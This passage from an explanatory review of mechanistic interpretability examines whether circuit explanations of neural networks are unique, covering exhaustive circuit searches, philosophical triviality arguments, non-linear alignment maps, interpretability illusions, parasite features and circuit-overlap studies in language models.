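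This growth is partly expected, because larger networks also have more candidates. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons has 10 connections and 1,024 possible sets of connections. With five neurons per layer, it has 40 connections and more than a trillion sets. The share of candidates that pass therefore need not rise with the count, but a higher count still makes it less likely that a researcher who stops at the first success has found the only one.

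Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, for up to four functions, presumably because the network had to compute more with the same neurons and so had fewer to spare. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up that also trained small networks on Boolean tasks, likewise found that wider layers produced many more equivalent circuits and that simpler tasks made circuits more redundant.

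Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to classify handwritten digits, searched its last layers, and found 3,209 circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) has since studied the question in pretrained language models, which are far too large to search exhaustively.

### Do the tests ask too little?

A circuit for XOR has to give only four yes-or-no answers, and random guessing would get all four right one time in 16. Some of the 85 circuits may therefore match the network on those four inputs and on little else. By contrast, the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed had to add 12,769 pairs of numbers.

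The averaging network shows how testing more inputs can rule out circuits that seemed faithful. Suppose we allow fractions and enter (0.4, 0). The counting half and the difference half both equal 0.4, so the full network outputs 0.4, which is above the cut-off. With either half deleted, the output is 0.2, which is below it. Neither half is therefore a faithful circuit over this wider range, although both were perfectly faithful on the original four inputs.

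The digit classifier partly answers the objection, since it receives images instead of two bits. However, the search covered only its last layers, and the earlier layers have probably largely separated the digits already. The remaining task may be nearly as simple as computing a logic gate.

Reading every activation as true or false also creates ambiguity. A neuron's activation might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With a cut-off of 0.25 it is an OR gate, and with a cut-off of 0.6 it is an AND gate. If high activations stand for "false", the same cut-offs give NOR and NAND gates. Some of these readings will fail because the next layer's values do not follow from them, but the remaining readings of different neurons can be combined. If six hidden neurons each had just under three valid readings, and the choices were independent, the circuit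 would have over 500 readings, about the average that Méloux and colleagues found.

The neuron in this example has three levels of activation. A researcher who allowed a variable with three values could describe it as counting its inputs, without choosing between OR and AND. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from requiring every variable to be Boolean. But allowing more kinds of variable would not necessarily reduce the number of algorithms that fit, because it also admits more candidates, and more flexible alignment maps make it even easier for an algorithm to pass.

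### Near-duplicates

Many of the counted explanations are variants of one another. If ten connections make no difference to a circuit's answers, there are 1,024 ways to keep or cut them, and each counts as a separate circuit. By Shapiro's test, all 1,024 would be a single realization, because the ten connections are causally irrelevant.

The readings overlap as well. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues examine a different XOR network, which has 59 perfect circuits. One table lists 24 readings that use only six sets of cut-offs, and another lists four formulas that all rewrite one scheme of AND and OR gates. The follow-up study reports that on simpler tasks, networks collapse to one causal pathway while their circuits become more redundant. This also suggests that having many equivalent circuits does not mean having many mechanisms.

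These discounts could reduce the 45,500 explanations to a much smaller number, but nobody has established how small. Identifiability still fails if two incompatible explanations remain, and Alice's and Bob's readings are distinct because they group the inputs differently. The figure of under 2 per cent is also hard to dismiss entirely, because minimal mappings already exclude neurons that add nothing. But it is stronger evidence of rival locations than of rival algorithms, because several mappings can place the same algorithm in different neurons.

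*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that the exhaustive searches found many incompatible explanations even for networks with random weights. A perfect score on these tests is therefore not enough to show that the network learned the proposed mechanism during training.

### Choosing the smallest circuit

Choosing the sparsest circuit, meaning the one with the fewest parts, does not guarantee a unique explanation. It removes circuits that differ only by useless connections, but many incompatible circuits in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues were both faithful and minimal. Training networks to be sparse does not do much better, since the follow-up study found that such methods correlate only weakly with uniqueness.

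*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that choosing the simplest circuit does not always single one out. In its example, a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Three circuits have zero error: A alone, B alone, and both together. The first two are tied for smallest. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the two nodes alike must rank these two circuits equally.

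Interventions break this tie. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B implies that the output stays at 0. The explanation that includes only A fails in the same way when we set B to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes matches both results, and it is the largest of the three, so a rule that favoured small circuits would have excluded the right answer.

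The averaging network works similarly. Each half has two hidden neurons and six connections, so we cannot choose between them by size. If we enter (0, 0) but set the activations in the difference half to their values on (1, 0), the output rises to 0.5 and the answer changes to "true". The counting half alone cannot explain this change.

*comparing across possible worlds*, a blog post on choosing between circuits, applied tests of this kind to a small trained network. The tests swap activations between a clean input and a corrupted one, either inside the circuit or in the rest of the network. Several circuits got perfect scores on whether their own activations could restore or disrupt the answer. A single set of neurons scored highest when the same tests were applied to everything outside the circuit. But circuits can connect those neurons in different ways, and the top variants all got the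 same score. Because the tests manipulate only activations, the post proposes examining the weights next.

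## Can any algorithm be read into any network?

Alice's and Bob's readings of the XOR network both passed with simple alignment maps, which only added and subtracted neurons. More complicated maps let more readings pass, and with no limit on the map, researchers can fit a network to almost any algorithm that computes the right function. Decades earlier, philosophers had similarly argued that even a rock or a wall could be read as running almost any algorithm.

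### Rocks and walls

In 1988 Putnam turned against the functionalism he had helped to found, arguing that every ordinary physical system realizes every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states. Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, a word-processing program. Shagrir (2012) points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that these claims imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organisation, which threatens any theory that defines minds by their computations.

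Putnam's argument uses a simple account of implementation, which Schweizer spells out. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if some mapping from its physical states to the computation's states makes the transitions match. Suppose someone presses a lamp's button once a minute, switching the lamp between off and on. A rock warming in the sun is in a new physical state every minute, say r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If "off" means "r₁ or r₃" and "on" means "r₂ or r₄", the rock alternates between off and on just as the lamp does. With other definitions, the same four states match a run of some other machine.

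Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the argument fails because a system implements a computation only if it would also have made the right transitions in other circumstances. The definitions cover only what the rock actually did. If nobody had pressed the button, the lamp would have stayed off, but the rock would have gone on warming. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a further requirement in Chalmers's account, that computational states have several components and each component has its own part of the physical system.

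Bishop's (2002) rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker claim than Putnam's. Bishop argued that, over a limited period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the sequence of states the automaton passes through in one run. Shagrir argued that even the stricter theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Shagrir's point matters more for trained networks, because researchers can test what a network would have done under other conditions and so rule out mappings that fit only one run.

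### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's demand measurable. It treats the algorithm and the network as causal models, each with variables and a rule for computing each variable from earlier ones. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, under some alignment map, matching interventions on the two have matching effects. In the strictest version, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019, each of the algorithm's variables has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups.

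Trained networks often spread a variable over many shared neurons, so later work added a step. A reversible function φ first converts a layer's activations h into an equal number of new coordinates, and each variable then gets its own coordinates. To swap in a variable from a source input, the researcher combines the two sets of coordinates and converts the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(the variable's coordinates from φ(h_source), the rest from φ(h_base)).

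The remaining layers then run from h′ as usual.

The choice of φ reflects an assumption about how networks store information. The identity map, which leaves the activations unchanged, assumes that variables occupy particular neurons. A linear map, usually a rotation, assumes that they occupy directions in activation space. A non-linear map allows almost any arrangement. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that need a non-linear map, because they store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model.

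Distributed alignment search finds φ by training it. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable will have, runs the algorithm with swapped values to get the correct answer, and adjusts φ until the network gives the same answer after the matching swap. Interchange intervention accuracy on new swaps then measures how well the alignment works. Because the search trains φ only to match the algorithm's final answers, a powerful φ might learn to produce those answers itself.

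### A relabelling that fits every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this risk has no limit in principle. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
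3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in the right order and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers swaps of values that some input can produce, including inputs on which the researcher has already intervened in earlier layers.

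The second assumption can fail because ReLU may map different inputs to the same output. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, randomly initialized transformers almost surely keep all inputs distinct. The third can fail if a language model's final layer prevents it from ever predicting some token, which seems rare in practice.

XOR illustrates the idea of the proof. The four inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) produce four different sets of activations in some layer. If we number the inputs from 1 to 4, φ can map each input's activations to that input's number written twice, giving the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first number in each pair is assigned to the algorithm's variable, and the second is spare. The first number identifies the input, so it determines the variable's value, whatever the variable is.

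A swap combines the source's first number with the base's second. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the result is (3, 1). No input produces this pair, so φ⁻¹ can translate it into any activations not already in use. The researcher picks activations that make the network give the same answer as the algorithm after the same swap. Such activations exist by the third assumption. There are infinitely many, because a small enough change to them leaves the answer the same, so each of the 12 mixed pairs can have different activations.

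Consider two algorithms for XOR. The first copies x into its variable and outputs "true" if the copy differs from y. The second uses its variable to record whether both inputs are 1, and outputs "true" if at least one input is 1 and the variable says "no". They give the same answers in normal use but respond differently to some swaps:

| Base | Source | Pair after the swap | First algorithm | Second algorithm |
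|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | (3, 1) | true | false |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | (3, 2) | false | true |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (4, 2) | false | false |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | (1, 4) | true | true |

φ⁻¹ sends (3, 1) to activations that lead to "true" if it is chosen to fit the first algorithm, and to activations that lead to "false" if it is chosen to fit the second. The network is the same in both cases, so the difference between the two algorithms comes entirely from the map. Pylyshyn and Hayes-Roth had objected similarly to Anderson's propositional theory of imagery, whose code carried out the computations of the theory it was supposed to rival.

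Unlike the rock, the relabelled network also matches the algorithm in what would have happened under other conditions. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. They think it probably applies to all the causal accounts of implementation that philosophers had proposed, including Chalmers's.

### Perfect alignment with random networks

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity, because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. In their first task, a network was given two pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. Psychologists have used versions of this task to test abstract thought in children and chimpanzees. Here each object was a list of four numbers, and the network, an MLP with three layers of 16 neurons, answered more than 99 per cent of cases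 correctly.

They tested three algorithms. The first checks each pair separately and then compares the results. The second checks only the left pair and then works out the answer in one step. The third copies the first object and then does everything else in one step.

With linear maps, the first two algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third layer, which could suggest that the network checks the pairs early and no longer keeps the results separately by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer supported that conclusion. The most complex maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy for the first algorithm on an MLP with random weights, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Simpler maps did better as the MLP's training progressed.

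The third algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, which seems to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear map trained on 1,000 swaps fitted more than 99 per cent of them, but one trained on 1.28 million fitted no more than 55 per cent. They conclude that their maps were probably too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes. They also checked whether the network had lost the identity of the first object. No two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same activations, so the information was probably still there.

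The distances between activations may explain why the maps could not use this information. In the third layer, the closest inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest inputs that disagreed on at least one were about 0.015 apart. The layer therefore separates inputs by the two equalities and preserves other details only as tiny differences, which a map would have to magnify. So in practice, even a fairly powerful map fits some algorithms much more easily than others, and how easily it fits them depends on properties of the network.

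The second task was indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. For "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the pattern is ABBA, so the algorithm outputs "Juana", the name that appears first.

Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes, and the alignment was perfect even for models with random weights. For the small models, alignment was somewhat worse after training than before, perhaps because their activations had become too similar to one another. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes the network can perform the task.

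The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later in training, and linear maps fitted almost perfectly only in the fully trained model. The linear maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

For the smallest random model, the map's training looked like a network learning a task. The error stayed level for a while and then dropped suddenly, much like the grokking that Nanda and colleagues studied. A random model contains no procedure for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied that procedure.

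### Linear or non-linear?

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can find any algorithm in any network. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, since a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network does not use. They proposed several ways to penalise complex or memorising probes but never settled on one.

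The theorem does not make linear maps trivial. The proof needs a map that can treat every combination separately, whereas a rotation of 16 activations has only 120 adjustable numbers, far too few to assign an arbitrary result to each of a million swaps. The Pythia results also support linear maps, because the maps' accuracy rose as the model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the map can add to the score.

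The theorem also guarantees nothing about inputs outside the set used to construct the map. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps remained perfect and linear maps did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the alignments with the random model depended on memorised names. Testing on new sentences is therefore not enough if they resemble the training sentences too closely. Sutter and colleagues ran this harder test on only one algorithm, so we don't know whether a rival algorithm would also have passed on the trained model.

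### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but think it threatens explanations more than it threatens the idea of implementation. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of admissible maps if some map in the class makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. If the class includes every map, almost every network implements every algorithm for its task, which they are inclined to accept. A researcher can use even a contrived map to find which changes to the network would produce the effects that the algorithm predicts.

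One objection to contrived maps is that they rarely lead to good explanations. Researchers want to predict what a network will do on untried inputs or after further training. According to this objection, a map must pick out parts of the network that play a role in how it handles new cases to support such predictions.

They illustrate this with two circuits for the task with two pairs of objects. The ordinary circuit has one gate for each pair and a third that compares the results. In the rival circuit, one gate checks the first pair, and another computes the whole answer directly from all four objects. The rival has no separate gate for the second pair, but a map can still recover whether that pair matches, because it does so exactly when the rival's two gates agree. The corresponding intervention is awkward, though, because to make the rival behave as if the first pair matched, a researcher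 must fix the first gate and rewire the other to ignore the first pair.

Suppose a child solves the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and we explain this by the ordinary circuit. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the child only has to judge whether the arrows match and can reuse the rest of the procedure. The rival circuit gives less reason to expect this, since it has no separate step for the second pair.

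The choice of map also affects what we can say a network represents. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions: part of the network must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. The third condition is hard to meet if the best explanation is always the one that fits perfectly. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm with this exception built in fits the network exactly, and under that description the network makes no mistake. To say the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

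Some evidence supports their emphasis on prediction. Jing Huang and colleagues used linear maps to locate causal variables in language models and found that these variables helped predict whether the models would handle new versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Canadian dollars or in Turkish lira. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks, and they do not propose a general one.

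### Illusions with linear maps

Restricting φ to linear maps does not guarantee a genuine alignment either. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" that requires only two directions in a network's activations. The activation along the first direction varies between inputs but does not affect the output. The second direction is dormant: the activation along it does not vary between inputs, but would affect the output if changed.

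Suppose the first activation is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal use, but a positive value would make the model write a plural verb. A singular base has the activations (−1, 0) and a plural source has (1, 0). If a researcher swaps only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the base moves to (0, 1) and the verb becomes plural. Swapping both activations in full would give (1, 0), which has no effect on the verb. The model must therefore control the verb's number somewhere else, even though the diagonal swap seems to show where the model stores number.

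Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a swap can involve an unused direction and still be genuine. Suppose instead that plural subjects produce (1, 1) and singular ones (−1, −1), and later layers again use only the second activation. The diagonal now stores the subject's number in a form that the model uses, even though the first activation has no effect. An unused component is therefore not enough to show that an alignment is illusory. The alignment in this example is genuine because the second activation already varied with the subject before anyone intervened.

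### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an illusion can arise without an unused or dormant direction, because an alignment map can connect two directions that a model uses for unrelated purposes. One, the discriminative direction, separates inputs by some property, and the other, the steering direction, changes the output. The combination is a parasite feature if the model itself does not connect the two.

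Their clearest example is an invented grammar rule under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are". A competent model does not follow this rule, but it has information about gender and a direction that controls whether a verb is singular or plural. A linear map can connect the two, so that swapping in a feminine subject pushes the model towards a plural verb.

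Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever both directions exist, do not coincide, and satisfy

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

The two groups of inputs are more than 2δ_disc apart along the discriminative direction. The map scales this difference and shifts the activations by the result along the steering direction. To change the answer from any starting point, the shift must be at least ε_max + δ_steer, where ε_max is the largest steering value of any input and δ_steer is the threshold for a definite answer.

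But the factor cannot be too large, because swapping two inputs in the same group should not change the answer. Such inputs differ by at most ε_spread, and this difference times the factor must be less than ε_gap, the smallest distance between an input's steering value and the threshold. For example, if the groups are 2 units apart and the required movement is 3, the factor must be at least 1.5. If ε_gap is 0.6, inputs in the same group must then differ by less than 0.4. This condition is easy to satisfy when the groups are tight and well separated. A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

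In experiments on Pythia-1B, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the resulting coordinates gave strong control over verb number from the subject's gender. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

The second case is more worrying because a researcher could easily believe the result. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99 per cent of two-digit additions correctly, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had included the hypothesis that it uses a variable for carrying the one. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91, because the ones digits add to 11, but none in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model has a carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps produced the predicted change with high accuracy.

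To examine the map, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in its two-dimensional space and recorded the network's answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 only when activations moved along the perpendicular diagonal. When they repeated the test for genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

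Removing the two dimensions from Llama lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. If the model relied on these dimensions to carry the one, removing them should have lowered its accuracy more. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model does not rely on them, because language models sometimes compensate for missing components. The researchers also used the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10, which would not be expected from any algorithm for carrying.

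Deciding whether a feature is parasitic still takes judgement, because the definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, and Sutter and colleagues offer only conditions that they think are generally sufficient for this. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but carrying is part of addition, so the addition case depends more on the geometry and the ablation. Parasite features also differ from the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues measured, because even if only one alignment passed every swap, it could still join two unrelated parts of the model.

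### Changes that preserve a genuine alignment

Even when a researcher has found a genuine alignment, another network or method of extracting features may represent the same concepts in different coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out which changes of coordinates are harmless when each concept occupies a block of several coordinates.

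Their theorem allows any reversible change within a block, followed by any reordering of coordinates that keeps track of which ones belong to each block. These changes preserve every causal abstraction built on the blocks, provided the researcher updates the alignment to match. Any other reversible change breaks at least one such abstraction.

XOR again provides an example. Let two concepts, x₁ and x₂, each take the value 0 or 1, and store them in the new coordinates

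y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, y₂ = x₂.

No information is lost, since x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂, but x₁ now depends on both coordinates. Setting x₁ to 0 used to fix one coordinate, and now it copies the current value of y₂ into y₁. The rival circuit of Geiger and colleagues mixes its variables in the same way, since recovering the judgement about the second pair requires comparing both gates. The theorem therefore makes precise how the rival differs from the ordinary circuit, even though a map can translate one into the other.

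Some abstractions survive a change that mixes blocks. For instance, adding a third variable from another block to both x₁ and x₂ does not affect the concept x₁ XOR x₂, because the two additions cancel. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that every abstraction survives such a change.

Zaghw and colleagues tried the idea on small autoencoders trained on artificial data, each with two blocks of two coordinates. Besides a reference model, they trained ten others and kept the four that reconstructed the data accurately. They changed one concept in the reference model and transferred the edit to the other four. The outputs had errors of at most 0.012 relative to the correct result, compared with about 0.007 for the same edits in the reference model.

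The theorem addresses differences between coordinate systems, not the original choice of alignment. It takes the blocks, the concepts and an exact causal abstraction as given. If an unrestricted map has produced a contrived alignment, harmless changes of coordinates will preserve it just as well as they would a genuine one.

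## Are explanations of large language models unique?

The exhaustive search that Méloux and colleagues used is impossible for GPT-2 Small, which has about 32,500 connections between its attention heads, MLPs, input and output. Researchers have instead searched whole models for circuits that differ as much as possible, or tested every subset of a small group of neurons.

### Two circuits for one task

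In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) mainly studied GPT-2 Small. They searched for circuits by giving every connection an adjustable score and training the scores while keeping the model's weights fixed. The training rewarded circuits that had few connections, did the task with every other connection set to zero, and disabled the rest of the model when removed. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

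On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the model must choose between "Mary" and "John", the search found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections in either circuit. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. On several grammar tasks and a Python task, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent. Across 20 searches on IOI, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The pattern was the same in Pythia-160M, though its circuits were less accurate.

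The penalty explains part of this variety. Without it, two IOI circuits found from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 per cent. Counting heads and MLPs instead of connections also raises the overlap to 64 per cent, but each circuit uses about 70 per cent of the model's components, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also looked for a core that every circuit needs. They found a circuit with three connections that chose the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. The connections run from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output. The head appears to be a copy-suppression head that Callum McDougall and colleagues identified in 2023. The circuit gives this head no information about where to attend, so the head probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers a name's score once for each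 appearance. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If this is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, whereas in the intact model copy suppression works against the correct name. A circuit can therefore be accurate on its own without showing how the whole model does the task.

Removing any one of the three connections from the full model barely changed its accuracy, while removing two lowered it to about 31 per cent. This is hard to explain because the three form a single chain, so removing one should be enough to break it. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three, the search found no IOI circuit above 80 per cent. The search did succeed on prompts with the names in one fixed order, but those are easier because the answer is always the first name or always the second.

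They also argue mathematically that low-overlap circuits should be common. There are so many possible sets of connections that, under certain conditions, two very different sets must have nearly the same effect on the output. They assume, but do not prove, that the two circuits also agree with the full model.

### Redundant mechanisms or one vote?

Several circuits may fit because the model contains redundant mechanisms, or because the researchers' tests and settings allow many descriptions of a single mechanism.

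Language models contain some redundancy. When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the name-mover heads from GPT-2 Small, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a similar "hydra effect", in which later parts of a model compensate when researchers remove a layer. This self-repair can make a removed component look less important than it normally is.

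Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are not backups of this kind, because all of them are active in normal operation. But they tested each circuit with the rest of the model set to zero, which does not show that it works the same way in the intact model. Another of their results suggests that the two IOI circuits are not independent. With the first circuit removed, the rest of the model did no better than guessing (46 per cent), although it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Either both circuits depend on the 96 shared connections, or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit when the first is missing.

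A vote among components could produce this pattern. Suppose 60 components each push the model one point towards the right name and 40 each push it one point away, which gives the right name a lead of 20. Any 25 of the 60 would produce the right name on their own. Removing those 25 leaves 35 points for the right name and 40 against, so the model outputs the wrong name. Two such groups with no components in common would each be sufficient and necessary, even though both are samples from the same vote.

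An experiment could distinguish this from real redundancy by removing the two circuits separately and then together:

| Arrangement | Lead in intact model | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parallel mechanisms worth 10 points each | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A does the work, and B supplies 15 points if A is lost | 20 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| A and B are groups of 25 from one vote | 20 | −5 | −5 | −30 |

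Recording B's contribution before and after A's removal would also show whether B compensates. The GPT-2 results look most like the vote, but the search rewarded circuits whose removal disables the model, so it would tend to miss parallel mechanisms. A fairer test would drop that reward. Researchers could also run the search on a hand-built network with only one mechanism. If the search still returned many different circuits, the variety would come from the search method.

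### How researchers' choices change the circuit

Chen and colleagues' own comparisons show that much of the variety among circuits comes from using a weak test. Another search method, Edge Pruning, found IOI circuits that overlapped by as little as 6.4 per cent when they only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The lowest overlap was 34 per cent when the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. Arbitrary settings can also change which circuit is found. A third method, ACDC, produced different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it examined the heads within a layer.

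The choice of prompts also matters. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) combined addition problems with a task where the model must recall which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 0 means the circuit does no better than an empty one and 1 means it matches the full model.

| Prompts used to find the circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
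|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts performs well on both tasks, but 98 per cent of its connections also appear in at least one of the single-task circuits. A researcher who thought all the prompts tested one task could easily mistake this combination for a single mechanism.

The same thing could happen within a task. Rai and colleagues varied details such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the object the model had to recall, then compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 Small, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, perhaps because the harder variant needs everything the easier one does and more. The remaining seven pairs, where neither circuit worked on the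 other's prompts, are the best evidence of separate mechanisms.

### Components or neurons?

Researchers must also choose the size of the units in a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLPs) with circuits made of single MLP neurons. They studied five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated every unit's effect on the answer and kept the top 10 per cent of units. Each task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of its prompts.

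They asked whether the same units recur in a circuit across a task's prompts (consistency) and whether removing a circuit hurts its own task more than removing another task's circuit does (specificity).

| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of a prompt's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

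Component circuits are consistent mainly because they are similar for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Removing such a circuit may show little more than that a language model depends on its MLPs. Neuron circuits are specific to a task but vary so much between prompts that they hardly describe the task as a whole. There were exceptions; for example, removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not reduce accuracy on that task. Features from sparse autoencoders, which Li and Subramani tested only in Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons.

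These results weaken the common argument that two tasks share an algorithm because they use the same components. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that IOI and the coloured-objects task share 78 per cent of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. Such overlap is weak evidence of a shared algorithm if unrelated tasks overlap too. They also correctly predicted how an intervention would affect the second task, which is much stronger evidence.

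The choice of method for estimating each unit's effect changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. Two standard methods produced component circuits for the same task that overlapped by 23 per cent, while one of those methods produced circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 56 per cent.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a small exhaustive search. For each question, the study tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 MLP neurons selected for their large estimated or measured effect on the answer.

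In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's logit lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. By this standard test, the selected neurons appear to be part of the mechanism for recalling capitals. But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model's performance depends on these neurons being active, but there is no evidence that they contain information about any particular country.

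The other experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify the intermediate answer, "Simba", before it can answer "Scar". The study copied the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, this made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Between one and eight of these neurons were usually enough.

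In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each change the answer. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer originally led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. The cut-off of 4 was chosen after some of the results were known, which weakens this comparison.

This pattern can arise because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the lead by half a logit. Four neurons can overturn a lead of 1.8 logits, so three separate groups of four could each do it. A lead of 4.8 logits requires ten neurons, and any two groups of ten must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, so whether alternative groups exist can depend on how close the model was to changing its answer, not only on its mechanism.

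### Three accounts of addition

These studies compare lists of parts, but researchers have also published rival accounts of the procedure language models use to add.

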